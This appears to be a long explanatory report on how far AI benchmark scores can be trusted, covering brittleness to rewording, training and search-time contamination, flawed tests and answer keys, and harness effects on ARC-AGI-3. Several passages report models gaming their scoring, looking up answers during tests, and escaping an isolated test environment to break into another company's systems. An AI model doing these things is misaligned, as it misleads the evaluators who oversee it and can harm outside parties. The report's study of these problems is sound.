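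As with other adversarial items, this selection makes the error rates a poor guide to everyday use. Suppose that models never fail 900 out of 1,000 everyday questions and fail each of the other 100 on 5% of tries, for an overall error rate of 0.5%. An exam that includes only questions with at least one error in 20 tries (four on each of five models) would exclude all 900 safe questions. It would include about 64 of the others, because each has a 64% chance of at least one error in 20 tries. The error rate on this exam would be 5%, ten times the rate for everyday questions.

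But the selection probably also let in some seeds that models rarely get wrong. A question that models fail on only 1% of tries has an 18% chance of producing at least one error in 20 tries, and even the models that failed it would likely get it right on a second run. The models in the final results were also mostly newer than the five in the selection panel. For both reasons, the exam's items are not uniformly hard for current models, although they are still not representative of ordinary questions.

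The results are better for comparing models on the same questions than for predicting how often any of them will fail in use. Even in comparisons, a seed that one company's model failed may be slightly unfair to that company, because the panel included only some developers' models. Google DeepMind wrote the exam and tested its own models on it, but this is less of a concern because none of them came first.

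### Why pictures cause most of the errors

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture. Misjudged positions, directions or paths account for 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects for another 23%. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, which explains only part of the 73%. The figures imply that the models were also about twice as likely to get an image prompt wrong as a text prompt. For a model that gets 3% of all answers wrong, the same split would mean error rates of about 4% on image prompts and 2% on text prompts.

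Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped far less on images than on text and symbolic tasks. This is probably because a model reasons from its first reading of the picture. If it miscounts five mugs as four, a longer chain of thought still uses the wrong number. With text, it can go back over the letters one by one. The models also couldn't run code, which might have let them crop or enlarge part of an image. Python had helped o3 a great deal with the ConceptARC puzzles shown as images.

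Simple visual failures were also more likely to enter the exam, because failing to count mugs looks especially absurd in a model that can prove theorems. The exam's overall error rate therefore mainly reflects how reliably models read pictures, and is weaker evidence about their reasoning. It doesn't bear directly on ARC-AGI-2 scores, because models ordinarily receive those puzzles as text.

### Rewording a question without changing the answer

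In the neon sign family, both the picture and the answer can change. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, isolated the effect of wording by altering the text of existing benchmark questions in ways that should leave the correct answer alone. Their changes fall into four groups:

- *Word-level changes*, such as typos, extra spaces, and words split in two or run together.
- *Padding*, which puts spaces, quotation marks, line breaks or other special characters before and after the prompt.
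- *Added context*, such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- *Paraphrases* of the question, which GPT-4o wrote.

To check that the altered questions still had the same answers, the researchers had a language model judge samples of them. Three experts also checked samples of the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words. The altered questions kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases judged.

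The table below shows how far some of the models' scores fell on six multiple-choice benchmarks in subjects such as general knowledge, logic and graduate-level science. Each figure is the drop caused by the most harmful change in the group, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
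| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 7.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4% | 21.6% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

Romanou and colleagues report that average performance fell by up to about 21%, but drops that large are typical only of the small models, and only for some changes. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, when the researchers added typos. Its loss in the table is higher, at 6.5%, because that figure uses the worst word-level change for each of the six benchmarks. The worst result is low partly by chance, so the figure also exaggerates the typical loss.

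Typos hurt the large models almost as much as the small one, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Paraphrases did almost no harm to most models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may cope well with ordinary rewording, but also that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by paraphrasing them in more standard language. Clumsier paraphrases written by people might lower scores more.

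The test conditions were also unusual for frontier models. The researchers asked for only the answer's letter on multiple-choice questions and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which they acknowledge understates what it can do. They report that sensitivity to wording persists across reasoning settings, but the table doesn't show how well a current model would do with more reasoning. A model might well correct the typos if it restated the question before answering.

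### How Brittlebench splits the variance

Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording and how much comes from some questions being harder than others. They record a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one, for every question under every wording. The total variance of these numbers then has two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

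The first part is large if the model always gets some questions right and others wrong, and the second is large if it gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. The researchers call the second part's share of the total variance the model's brittleness, and report that it can be as high as half.

That doesn't mean half of the answers change with the wording. Suppose a model faces ten questions. It gets eight right under every wording, one wrong under every wording, and one right under half of the wordings. Its average score is 85%, so the total variance of its results, each scored 1 or 0, is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Only the last question's result varies with the wording. Its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 0.025 when averaged over the ten questions. The brittleness is therefore 0.025 / 0.1275, or about 20%, even though the wording affects only one question in ten.

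Now suppose an improved model also gets the ninth question right every time. Its average rises to 95% and the total variance falls to 0.0475, while the variance due to wording stays at 0.025. Its brittleness is now 53%, although it does better on one question and no worse on any other. A high brittleness score can therefore mean that a model has few consistent failures left. To compare how often models change their answers, readers need the variance due to wording as well as its share of the total.

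The wording component can also include some ordinary randomness. Romanou and colleagues ran each question once per wording, so they can't tell whether an answer changed because of a typo or would have changed anyway, and so they treat their estimate as an upper limit. The problem is smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. Running each wording several times would separate the two effects.

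### Changes in the ranking

A single type of change altered the relative ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This is a good reason to distrust rankings based on small differences, but it doesn't imply large changes in the rankings. In a list of eight models, if each of the seven neighbouring pairs had an independent 13% chance of swapping places, at least one swap would occur 62% of the time. Most such swaps would involve models with nearly equal scores, and rerunning the original questions might also produce some of them.

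A change of wording matters more when it reverses a large difference between models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 lost almost the same amount when questions were padded, but their losses differed by about five points when questions were paraphrased. A customer choosing between two models whose scores differ by two or three points could easily reach the opposite conclusion with a differently worded test. GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 when symbols replaced the digits, which is more than the difference between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

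### Changing the numbers

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, a well-known early example of changing the numbers. It turns school arithmetic problems into templates, which researchers can fill with different names and numbers to make many versions.

The Alice in Wonderland problem applies the same idea to a single question. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) made four versions with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt type.

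The results varied far more than chance would explain. In 60 tries at each version, GPT-4 was right almost every time on one and almost never on another. Repeating either version alone would have made the model look consistent, and averaging the two would have suggested that it was guessing. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared versions that a person would find equally easy.

Nezhurina and colleagues also checked whether the models had trouble with any single step. They kept the sentence about Alice's family but asked how many siblings she has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. The models reliably solved every version of these control questions, so they could read the numbers, add one and count Alice as a girl. They had trouble combining these steps to work out the family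 from the brother's point of view.

Models that reason at length before answering, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did clearly better than conventional models, but their results still varied widely between versions of the same question. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the findings may not hold for current models.

### Changing the condition

RoR-Bench consists of puzzles paired with altered versions that the original solution method no longer solves. For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 17 people collect simple puzzles from the internet, mostly brain-teasers on blogs and children's reasoning puzzles, and change a key phrase in each. The benchmark has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, all in Chinese.

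In one pair of questions, two cars start at the same time from cities 300 km apart, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. In the original, they drive toward each other and meet after 300 / 130, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 failed both the altered version and an English translation of it. The translation has the cars travelling "in the opposite directions", which could also describe cars approaching each other. The Chinese wording doesn't have this ambiguity.

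The table shows the text results for several of the best models, averaged over five tries per problem. For the last column, the researchers also told the models that the problem was correct and that they should follow its literal meaning.

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Altered, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
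| o3-mini, high setting | 86.0% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |

The average drop across all the models was about 52 percentage points. Extended reasoning didn't seem to help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% on the altered problems with extended reasoning and 26.8% without it. o1's score also fell on the image problems, from 90.2% to 18.6%.

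A model might reasonably treat the altered phrase as a slip, since someone who asks when two cars will meet presumably expects them to meet. The added instruction, which tests this explanation, recovered 11 of the 56 points o1 had lost, so assumed typing errors explain part of its failure but probably not most of it. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. With it, models often became too literal, for example by disputing the meaning of "fair" when a problem asked whether a game was fair.

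Problems without a solution were especially difficult, and some models recognised fewer than 10% of them as unsolvable. But only 32 of the 158 text problems are unsolvable, so failing all of them would lower a model's score by about 20 points. Most of o1's drop must come from altered problems that do have an answer.

The size of the drop still depends on how Yan and colleagues chose the questions. They picked originals that strong models already solved well, but did not require this of the altered versions. Scores would therefore probably fall somewhat even if the alterations did not mislead the models. A better comparison would include a third set of problems that need the same new methods as the altered ones but do not resemble famous puzzles. If models solved that set easily, the resemblance would be the cause of their errors on the altered problems.

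The errors on the altered problems also can't be slips that a model makes on one try but not the next. Even when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of five tries was right, the scores dropped substantially. The models were often consistently wrong, like the ones that answered with the Fibonacci sequence when Jang and colleagues asked about a pair of infertile rabbits. Taking the most common of several answers from such a model would make it look more certain but wouldn't correct the error.

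### Newer models and used-up questions

All the models in Yan and colleagues' results date from early 2025 or before, so the 50-point drops don't describe the frontier models of late 2026. Humanity's First Exam provides more recent evidence, but its variations don't change the method needed, so they lack the trap in Yan and colleagues' questions. The best model on the exam has a 7.6-point gap between the share of question families it solves at least once and the share it solves every time. The exam was new in November 2026, so these results alone don't show whether such gaps are shrinking.

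Comparing these results with the failures that models made in May and June 2026 would exaggerate any progress, because the researchers chose the questions for those failures. A question included because of a rare mistake would look easier on the next run, even if the models had not improved. A fair comparison would require rerunning the old models alongside the new ones, preferably on questions that neither had helped to select. Even so, a model that gets all 16 answers right for 92.4% of families is much more consistent than one whose success on the Alice problem depends on the numbers in it.

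Retesting new models on the older questions would be less informative, because the questions are public. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the Alice problem, it went from solving almost none of the variations to performing strongly on all of them. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on versions of the problem published before and after the model's release, and found signs that the earlier versions had leaked into its training data. A current model that solves the two-car problem may therefore have either learned to read conditions carefully or seen the problem before.

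Google DeepMind has kept 432 of its 544 prompts private for this reason. It is also running a public competition, with $50,000 in prizes, for new everyday questions that current models get wrong. The new questions would keep the exam difficult as models improve. But if each new edition consists of the latest failures, scores could stay flat while models get more reliable on ordinary questions. Tracking progress would therefore require keeping some of the old private questions in every edition.

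## When can a model score well without solving the task?

A model can earn a high score without solving the tasks if a task gives away its solution, if the model saw the task in training, if it finds the answer online during the test, or if the scoring software accepts incorrect solutions. Researchers have measured all four, mostly on coding and search benchmarks, where they can inspect the models' patches and search logs. Mistakes in the tasks can also raise or lower a score.

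### Fixes written in the bug report

SWE-bench is a benchmark of 2,294 real software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote alongside their own fix.

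*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches that GPT-4 had written in a harness called SWE-agent and that had passed all the tests. For 82 of the patches, or 33%, the solution appeared in the issue or in the comments below it. One issue from the mathematics library SymPy contained the exact code needed. Another 78 patches, or 31%, were wrong, incomplete or in a different part of the code from the developers' fix, but the tests were too weak to reject them.

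That left 91 good patches, or 3.97% of the 2,294 problems, compared with an original score of 12.47%. (The paper also gives a corrected score of 5.49%, which doesn't match its counts.) The 3.97% figure probably understates what the system could do, because it counts every leaked item as a failure, although GPT-4 might have solved some without the leak. It also leaves out 35 patches because their logs didn't show that all the tests had passed.

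It is also unclear whether the model saw the comments. Aleithan and colleagues write that models receive them, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a set-up that provides only the issue text and the code. In that set-up, the model would not have seen a solution that appeared only in the comments.

The same problem affected SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI released in August 2024 after engineers screened out unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Aleithan and colleagues found that solutions had been leaked for 37 of the 112 patches that passed in that subset. Three researchers judged the patches separately and then settled their disagreements, but all three were from the same team. GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models are tested on the same issues. Models sometimes adopt even wrong hints that were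 planted, so they would probably use a correct fix supplied by the person who reported the bug.

### Answers seen in training

SWE-bench Verified became a standard coding test for new models, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. One reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involved the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a new parameter called edit_only that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's chain of thought contained the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

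OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the set. GPT-5 had access to the official fix and had 15 turns to draw out details it had not already revealed. Another model rated the replies, and people reviewed the strongest examples. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the official fix or word-for-word details of the problem.

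The published examples vary in strength. GPT-5.2 produced the new line of a Django fix from a short hint. The line checks for a missing username or password, and the hint had mentioned the username, so only the password check had to come from memory or a good guess. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of an astronomy library word for word, but the fix deleted those lines, so any agent taking the test would see them in the project's code. Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and its fix from little more than the task's number. The description includes the corrected code, so the task's prompt may also give away the solution.

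OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts them for four other models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece, without the code, and checked whether the model added details it had not been given. Every model added such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests. The 65% figure is a loose measure of memory because it includes naming the file or function that needed changing, which a programmer who knows Django could often guess.

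The same study tested whether this familiarity raises scores. Chen and colleagues reworded the issues, renamed files and functions (QuerySet became LedgerSuite, for example), reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. They ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten versions to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Scores stayed about the same when the researchers made these changes to issues from after the models' release, so the changes themselves do not seem to make problems harder.

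The drop probably reflects more than memorized answers. Over 80% of the extra steps models took on the disguised code were spent navigating it. A person who had worked on Django for years would also slow down if somebody renamed everything. Knowing a popular project well helps in real programming, but it makes the score a poor guide to how the model would do on a company's private code.

### Answers found online during the test

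A model with web access can find the answers to benchmark items published after its training ended. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that a benchmark's makers can't rule this out in advance, because it depends on what the model could access and what it looked up in a particular run.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own tests for cases where models succeeded without solving the task. On SWE-bench Verified, some models had looked up newer versions of a project's code, which could contain the fix. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, some had searched for published walkthroughs. CAISI reports that successes obtained this way made up at least 0.1% of the logs on SWE-bench Verified and at least 0.3% on Cybench.

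The rates are higher for agents designed to search. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Scale AI, 2025) tested such agents on three question-and-answer benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the benchmark's own data, including the answers, on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the overall score fell by less than half a point (0.03 × 15). Other websites also had some of the answers, so the full effect of leaks could be larger.

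*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for leaks anywhere on the web, using six medical benchmarks. It mainly studies Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose every search and page visit the researchers could read. The paper reports that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, on a sample of 149 biology, chemistry and medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test.

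That estimate looks too high. It matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where its searches found no benchmark-related sites (20.8%). These are different sets of questions, and one may be easier than the other. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which could have added at most two points to its score.

MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, had far more leaks. The agent came across the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%, and got about 95% of those right. Web search raised its total score from 72.5% to 87.3%. How much of this came from leaks depends on how the agent would otherwise have done on the 507 questions:

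- *At 72.5%*, its overall rate without search, leaks would account for about 5.4 points of the total.
- *At 90.2%*, its rate where searches turned up no benchmark-related sites, they would account for about 1.1 points.

On either assumption, most of the 15-point gain came from ordinary research. The estimate is rough because the leaked questions may have been harder or easier than the rest, and because the automatic detector missed about one leak in six on a benchmark where people checked its results.

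A model that finds an answer online may not have needed it. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks are unlikely to have added more than two or three points. It may have already known many of those answers from training.

Memory appears to matter more than leaked pages on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts that is supposed to require web search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) replaces its questions with ones about facts from the previous 90 days. According to The Decoder, every model got fewer than 2% of the new questions right without tools. With tools, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people solved a similar number of the new questions and took about as long. A model that knows the underlying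 facts can guess a BrowseComp answer and use its searches to confirm it, even if it never saw the question in training.

### Scoring software that accepts unsolved tasks

A model can also score well without giving an answer if it can influence the software that judges it. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that exploited this weakness in eight widely used agent benchmarks, in which models carry out tasks on a computer. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent scored 100% on five of them, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any of the tasks. The researchers blame poor separation between the agent and the system that scores it.

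The result proves that an agent can score high on these benchmarks without being able to do the tasks. The team designed its agent to do this, so the result doesn't show that any published score was achieved the same way. The researchers had not submitted the work for peer review as of April 2026.

Ordinary models sometimes game the scoring too. Buntz reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet manipulated their scoring. This happened in every attempt at certain research-engineering tasks where the model could see the scoring function, but the rate could be much lower when the scoring is hidden. Models can also benefit from poor scoring without trying to, as GPT-4 did when its faulty patches passed weak tests.

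It can be hard to tell whether a model was trying to get the answers or exploit the scoring system. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key, while an independent investigation concluded that they were targeting the scorer. The two problems need different remedies, because securing the answers does not fix a scorer that accepts bad work.

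### Tests and answer keys that are wrong

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that many of its tests reject correct solutions. The company audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems, were flawed:

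- *In 35.5% of the audited problems*, the tests insisted on details of implementation that the issue didn't specify. One set of tests looked for a function named get_annotation, although the issue never mentioned that name.
- *In 18.8%*, the tests checked for additional functions that nobody had asked the model to provide. In one case, they covered three separate bugs when the model had been told about only one.
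- *The other 5.1%* had a mixture of faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500, so a model that failed all of them but solved the rest would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement through better programming. A score well above 84% would suggest that a model had remembered or guessed the details that the tests require.

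OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified and was also testing its own models on it, so the finding that many failures were unfair suited the company. Chen and colleagues have since found independent evidence of contamination, but they did not re-examine the tests that OpenAI called flawed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in February. In July 2026, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The review would have missed any faults in tasks that the filter didn't flag. OpenAI mentions no check by an outside group.

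Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lax. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' figure was 4.1%. About another 23–25% of the tasks have different faults, most of which would probably make a correct solution fail. A model that failed all of these tasks could score at most about 77%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. They must therefore have passed some tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions, either by guessing the missing requirements or by remembering them. OpenAI's earlier probing had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, which is some reason to think guessing is the better explanation.

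In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) at MIT examined whether faulty questions explained all the remaining errors on fifteen older benchmarks where models already scored highly. They gave samples of the questions to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. On the fourteen text benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the key for 26.

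Cleaning the questions reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, so most of the apparent failures there came from flaws in the benchmark. The average fell less on GSM8K, which has slightly harder school problems, from 10.1 to 5.2. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. The best of the 24 models, o1, still made 13 errors on the 2,752 cleaned text questions.

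Some of these errors followed a pattern. One problem asks how many six-seat buses are needed for 4,422 students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems with a prime number as the answer. The pattern would have been hard to notice while most of the errors seemed to come from bad questions.

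In a limited outside check of the cleaning, Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections for 100 of the high school mathematics questions with those a separate project had obtained from human experts, and the two agreed on 99. They attribute the one disagreement to an error in the other project. They acknowledge that their method misses a wrong answer key if every model gives the same wrong answer. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the error counts are out of date, but the study is good evidence that faulty questions can hide real failures.

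### A test with ten leaks and five wrong keys

Suppose a test has 100 items. Ten have leaked answers, and five others have incorrect answers in the key. A model's true score is the number of items it could solve without leaks, marked against a correct key. If the model uses every leaked answer and its reported score is 80, its true score could be anywhere from 65 to 85.

| Case | Sound items solved (of 85) | Leaked items it could have solved alone (of 10) | The 5 items with wrong keys | Reported score | True score |
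|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most inflated | 65 | 0 | Gives the wrong recorded answer every time | 80 | 65 |
| Inflated by leaks alone | 70 | 0 | Gives other wrong answers | 80 | 70 |
| Errors cancel out | 70 | 5 | Solves all 5 but gets no credit | 80 | 80 |
| Most deflated | 70 | 10 | Solves all 5 but gets no credit | 80 | 85 |

The extremes are unlikely, because a model that solves most of the sound items could probably solve most of the others too. Suppose it can solve the same share p of every kind of item, and never happens to match a wrong key. Then:

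reported score = 85p + 10

true score = 100p

reported − true = 10 − 15p

The reported score is accurate when a model can solve two-thirds of the items. A weak model that can solve 20% of them gets a score of 27, while a strong one that can solve 90% gets 86.5. The same flaws overstate the weak model's ability by 7 points and understate the strong one's by 3.5, so the two look closer than they are. A model that solved every item correctly would score only 95. Any model that scores higher has reproduced at least one wrong answer in the key, either from memory or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

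### The charge that laboratories train on the answers

There is strong evidence that models have seen some of the test answers, and the tests on disguised code suggest that familiarity has raised scores. There is much weaker evidence for the common accusation that AI companies train their models on the answers deliberately.

The companies certainly have a motive. As Buntz observes, they advertise benchmark scores, and investors use the scores to justify valuations. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data of most frontier models. Angulo and colleagues note that questioning such a model can't prove that it never saw an item, so a company that cheated carefully might never be caught. (The suspicion that companies trained on ARC-like puzzles is a different matter, since it concerns practice rather than known answers.)

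Models could have picked up SWE-bench's answers without anybody intending it. The fixes are part of popular open-source projects, which companies have good reasons to train on. They also appear in release notes and online discussions. A company that removed every benchmark file from its data could still train on the same fixes in Django's own code. This would explain why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all memorized some of them.

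The scores are also evidence against thorough cheating. The official fixes pass SWE-bench's tests by design, including the unfair ones, so a model that had memorized all 500 fixes should score close to 100%. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. A company could have cheated more cautiously, by training on some of the answers or stopping short of a suspicious score, but that is harder to reconcile with the idea that the scores come only from memorized answers. The models also solved some issues from after their release, whose fixes they could not have memorized.

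OpenAI published evidence against its own model, which counts a little in its favour. It would count for more if the audit had not also given OpenAI an excuse for many of the model's failures and implicated two competitors.

A company might also know that its filters miss many test items and do little about it because the leaks raise its scores, which would fall between accident and fraud. The evidence on SWE-bench isn't enough to tell this apart from an honest failure to clean an enormous collection of public code. An innocent explanation would be much harder to find if a model recited answers from a private test set that its maker had received only for scoring. Neither OpenAI nor Chen and colleagues could have found such a case in SWE-bench Verified, because all of its items are public.

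## How much do the test set-up and the scoring rule change the result?

Leaked answers and weak tests mostly push scores up. The software around a model, called a harness, and the rule for marking its work can also push a score down, sometimes so far that it becomes a poor guide to the model's ability. For example, ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed grids of ARC-AGI-2 with small games. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games in two harnesses, and the model scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

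### From moves in a game to a percentage

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. At each turn the player presses one of five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and the grid changes. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game is a series of levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

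Of the 135 games, 25 are public and deliberately easier than the rest. Official scores for commercial models come from a semi-private set of 55, and ARC Prize keeps the other 55 for its competition.

The designers wanted to measure how efficiently a player learns, so the score depends on the number of actions the player takes. Only moves in the game count, however long the model thinks before each one. The basic formula for a level is

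level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If the human baseline is ten actions and the model takes a hundred, the ratio is 0.1, which is squared to give a score of 1% for the level. *ARC-AGI-3* justifies the squaring as a penalty for trying moves blindly. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, instead of the 50% it would score without squaring. A model that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, which offsets slower levels in the same game.

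Later levels also carry more weight. In a five-level game the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Here is an invented run:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Model actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 90 | 11.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | Stopped at 200 | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% |

The model finished three of the five levels, but its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 11.1) / 15, or about 12%. A model that finished all five at half the human efficiency would score 25%. One that matched human efficiency on the first three levels but didn't finish the last two would score 40%.

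The run stops at 200 actions because ARC Prize, to save money, cuts a model off at five times the median human count. The hundred-action example could not occur under this limit. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible because a level finished that slowly would earn at most about 4%. This is true of the level itself, but the levels come in sequence, so a model cut off just before it would have worked out the rules also loses its chance at the later levels, which are worth more.

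A score of 100% does not represent a typical person. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%. In the April edition of the benchmark's paper, Opus 4.6 is first with 0.50%. Over 55 games, that increase of 0.25 percentage points equals about one-seventh of a game, so the order of models at this level means very little.

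Such low scores are also hard to interpret. Suppose each of the 55 games had five levels. A model that finished the first level of every game, but took four times as many actions as people do, would score 0.42%. So would a model that matched people on the first level of three or four games and finished nothing else.

### Replays of two models that scored under 1%

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models on the public games to find out how such scores come about. The researchers wrote out a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

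The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to rotate a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth move and the key that dipped it in paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two, and it scored zero.

The models also misidentified new games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, then used their moves to test the rules of those games. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout.

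Sometimes a model passed a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The first level could be completed despite this mistake. The second required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking on targets to "fill" them until the run ended. In another game, it understood the first level and discovered the second level's new mechanism at move 227, but then began to follow rules that didn't exist.

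The ka59 case resembles the ConceptARC grids that were correct but came with an unintended rule. In an ordinary puzzle, this would have counted as a success. But the game continued, and the next level exposed the mistake, so Opus 4.7 scored only 2.04% for the game.

ARC Prize also reports that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept reconsidering what sort of game it was playing. It doesn't say how many runs failed in each way. GPT-5.5 also didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so the researchers had to study it in a separate mode that prompted it to explain itself, which may have changed how it played.

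### Two settings and GPT-5.6 Sol

Both models had played in ARC Prize's standard harness. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that this harness had limited the performance of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which officially scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to two features of the set-up.

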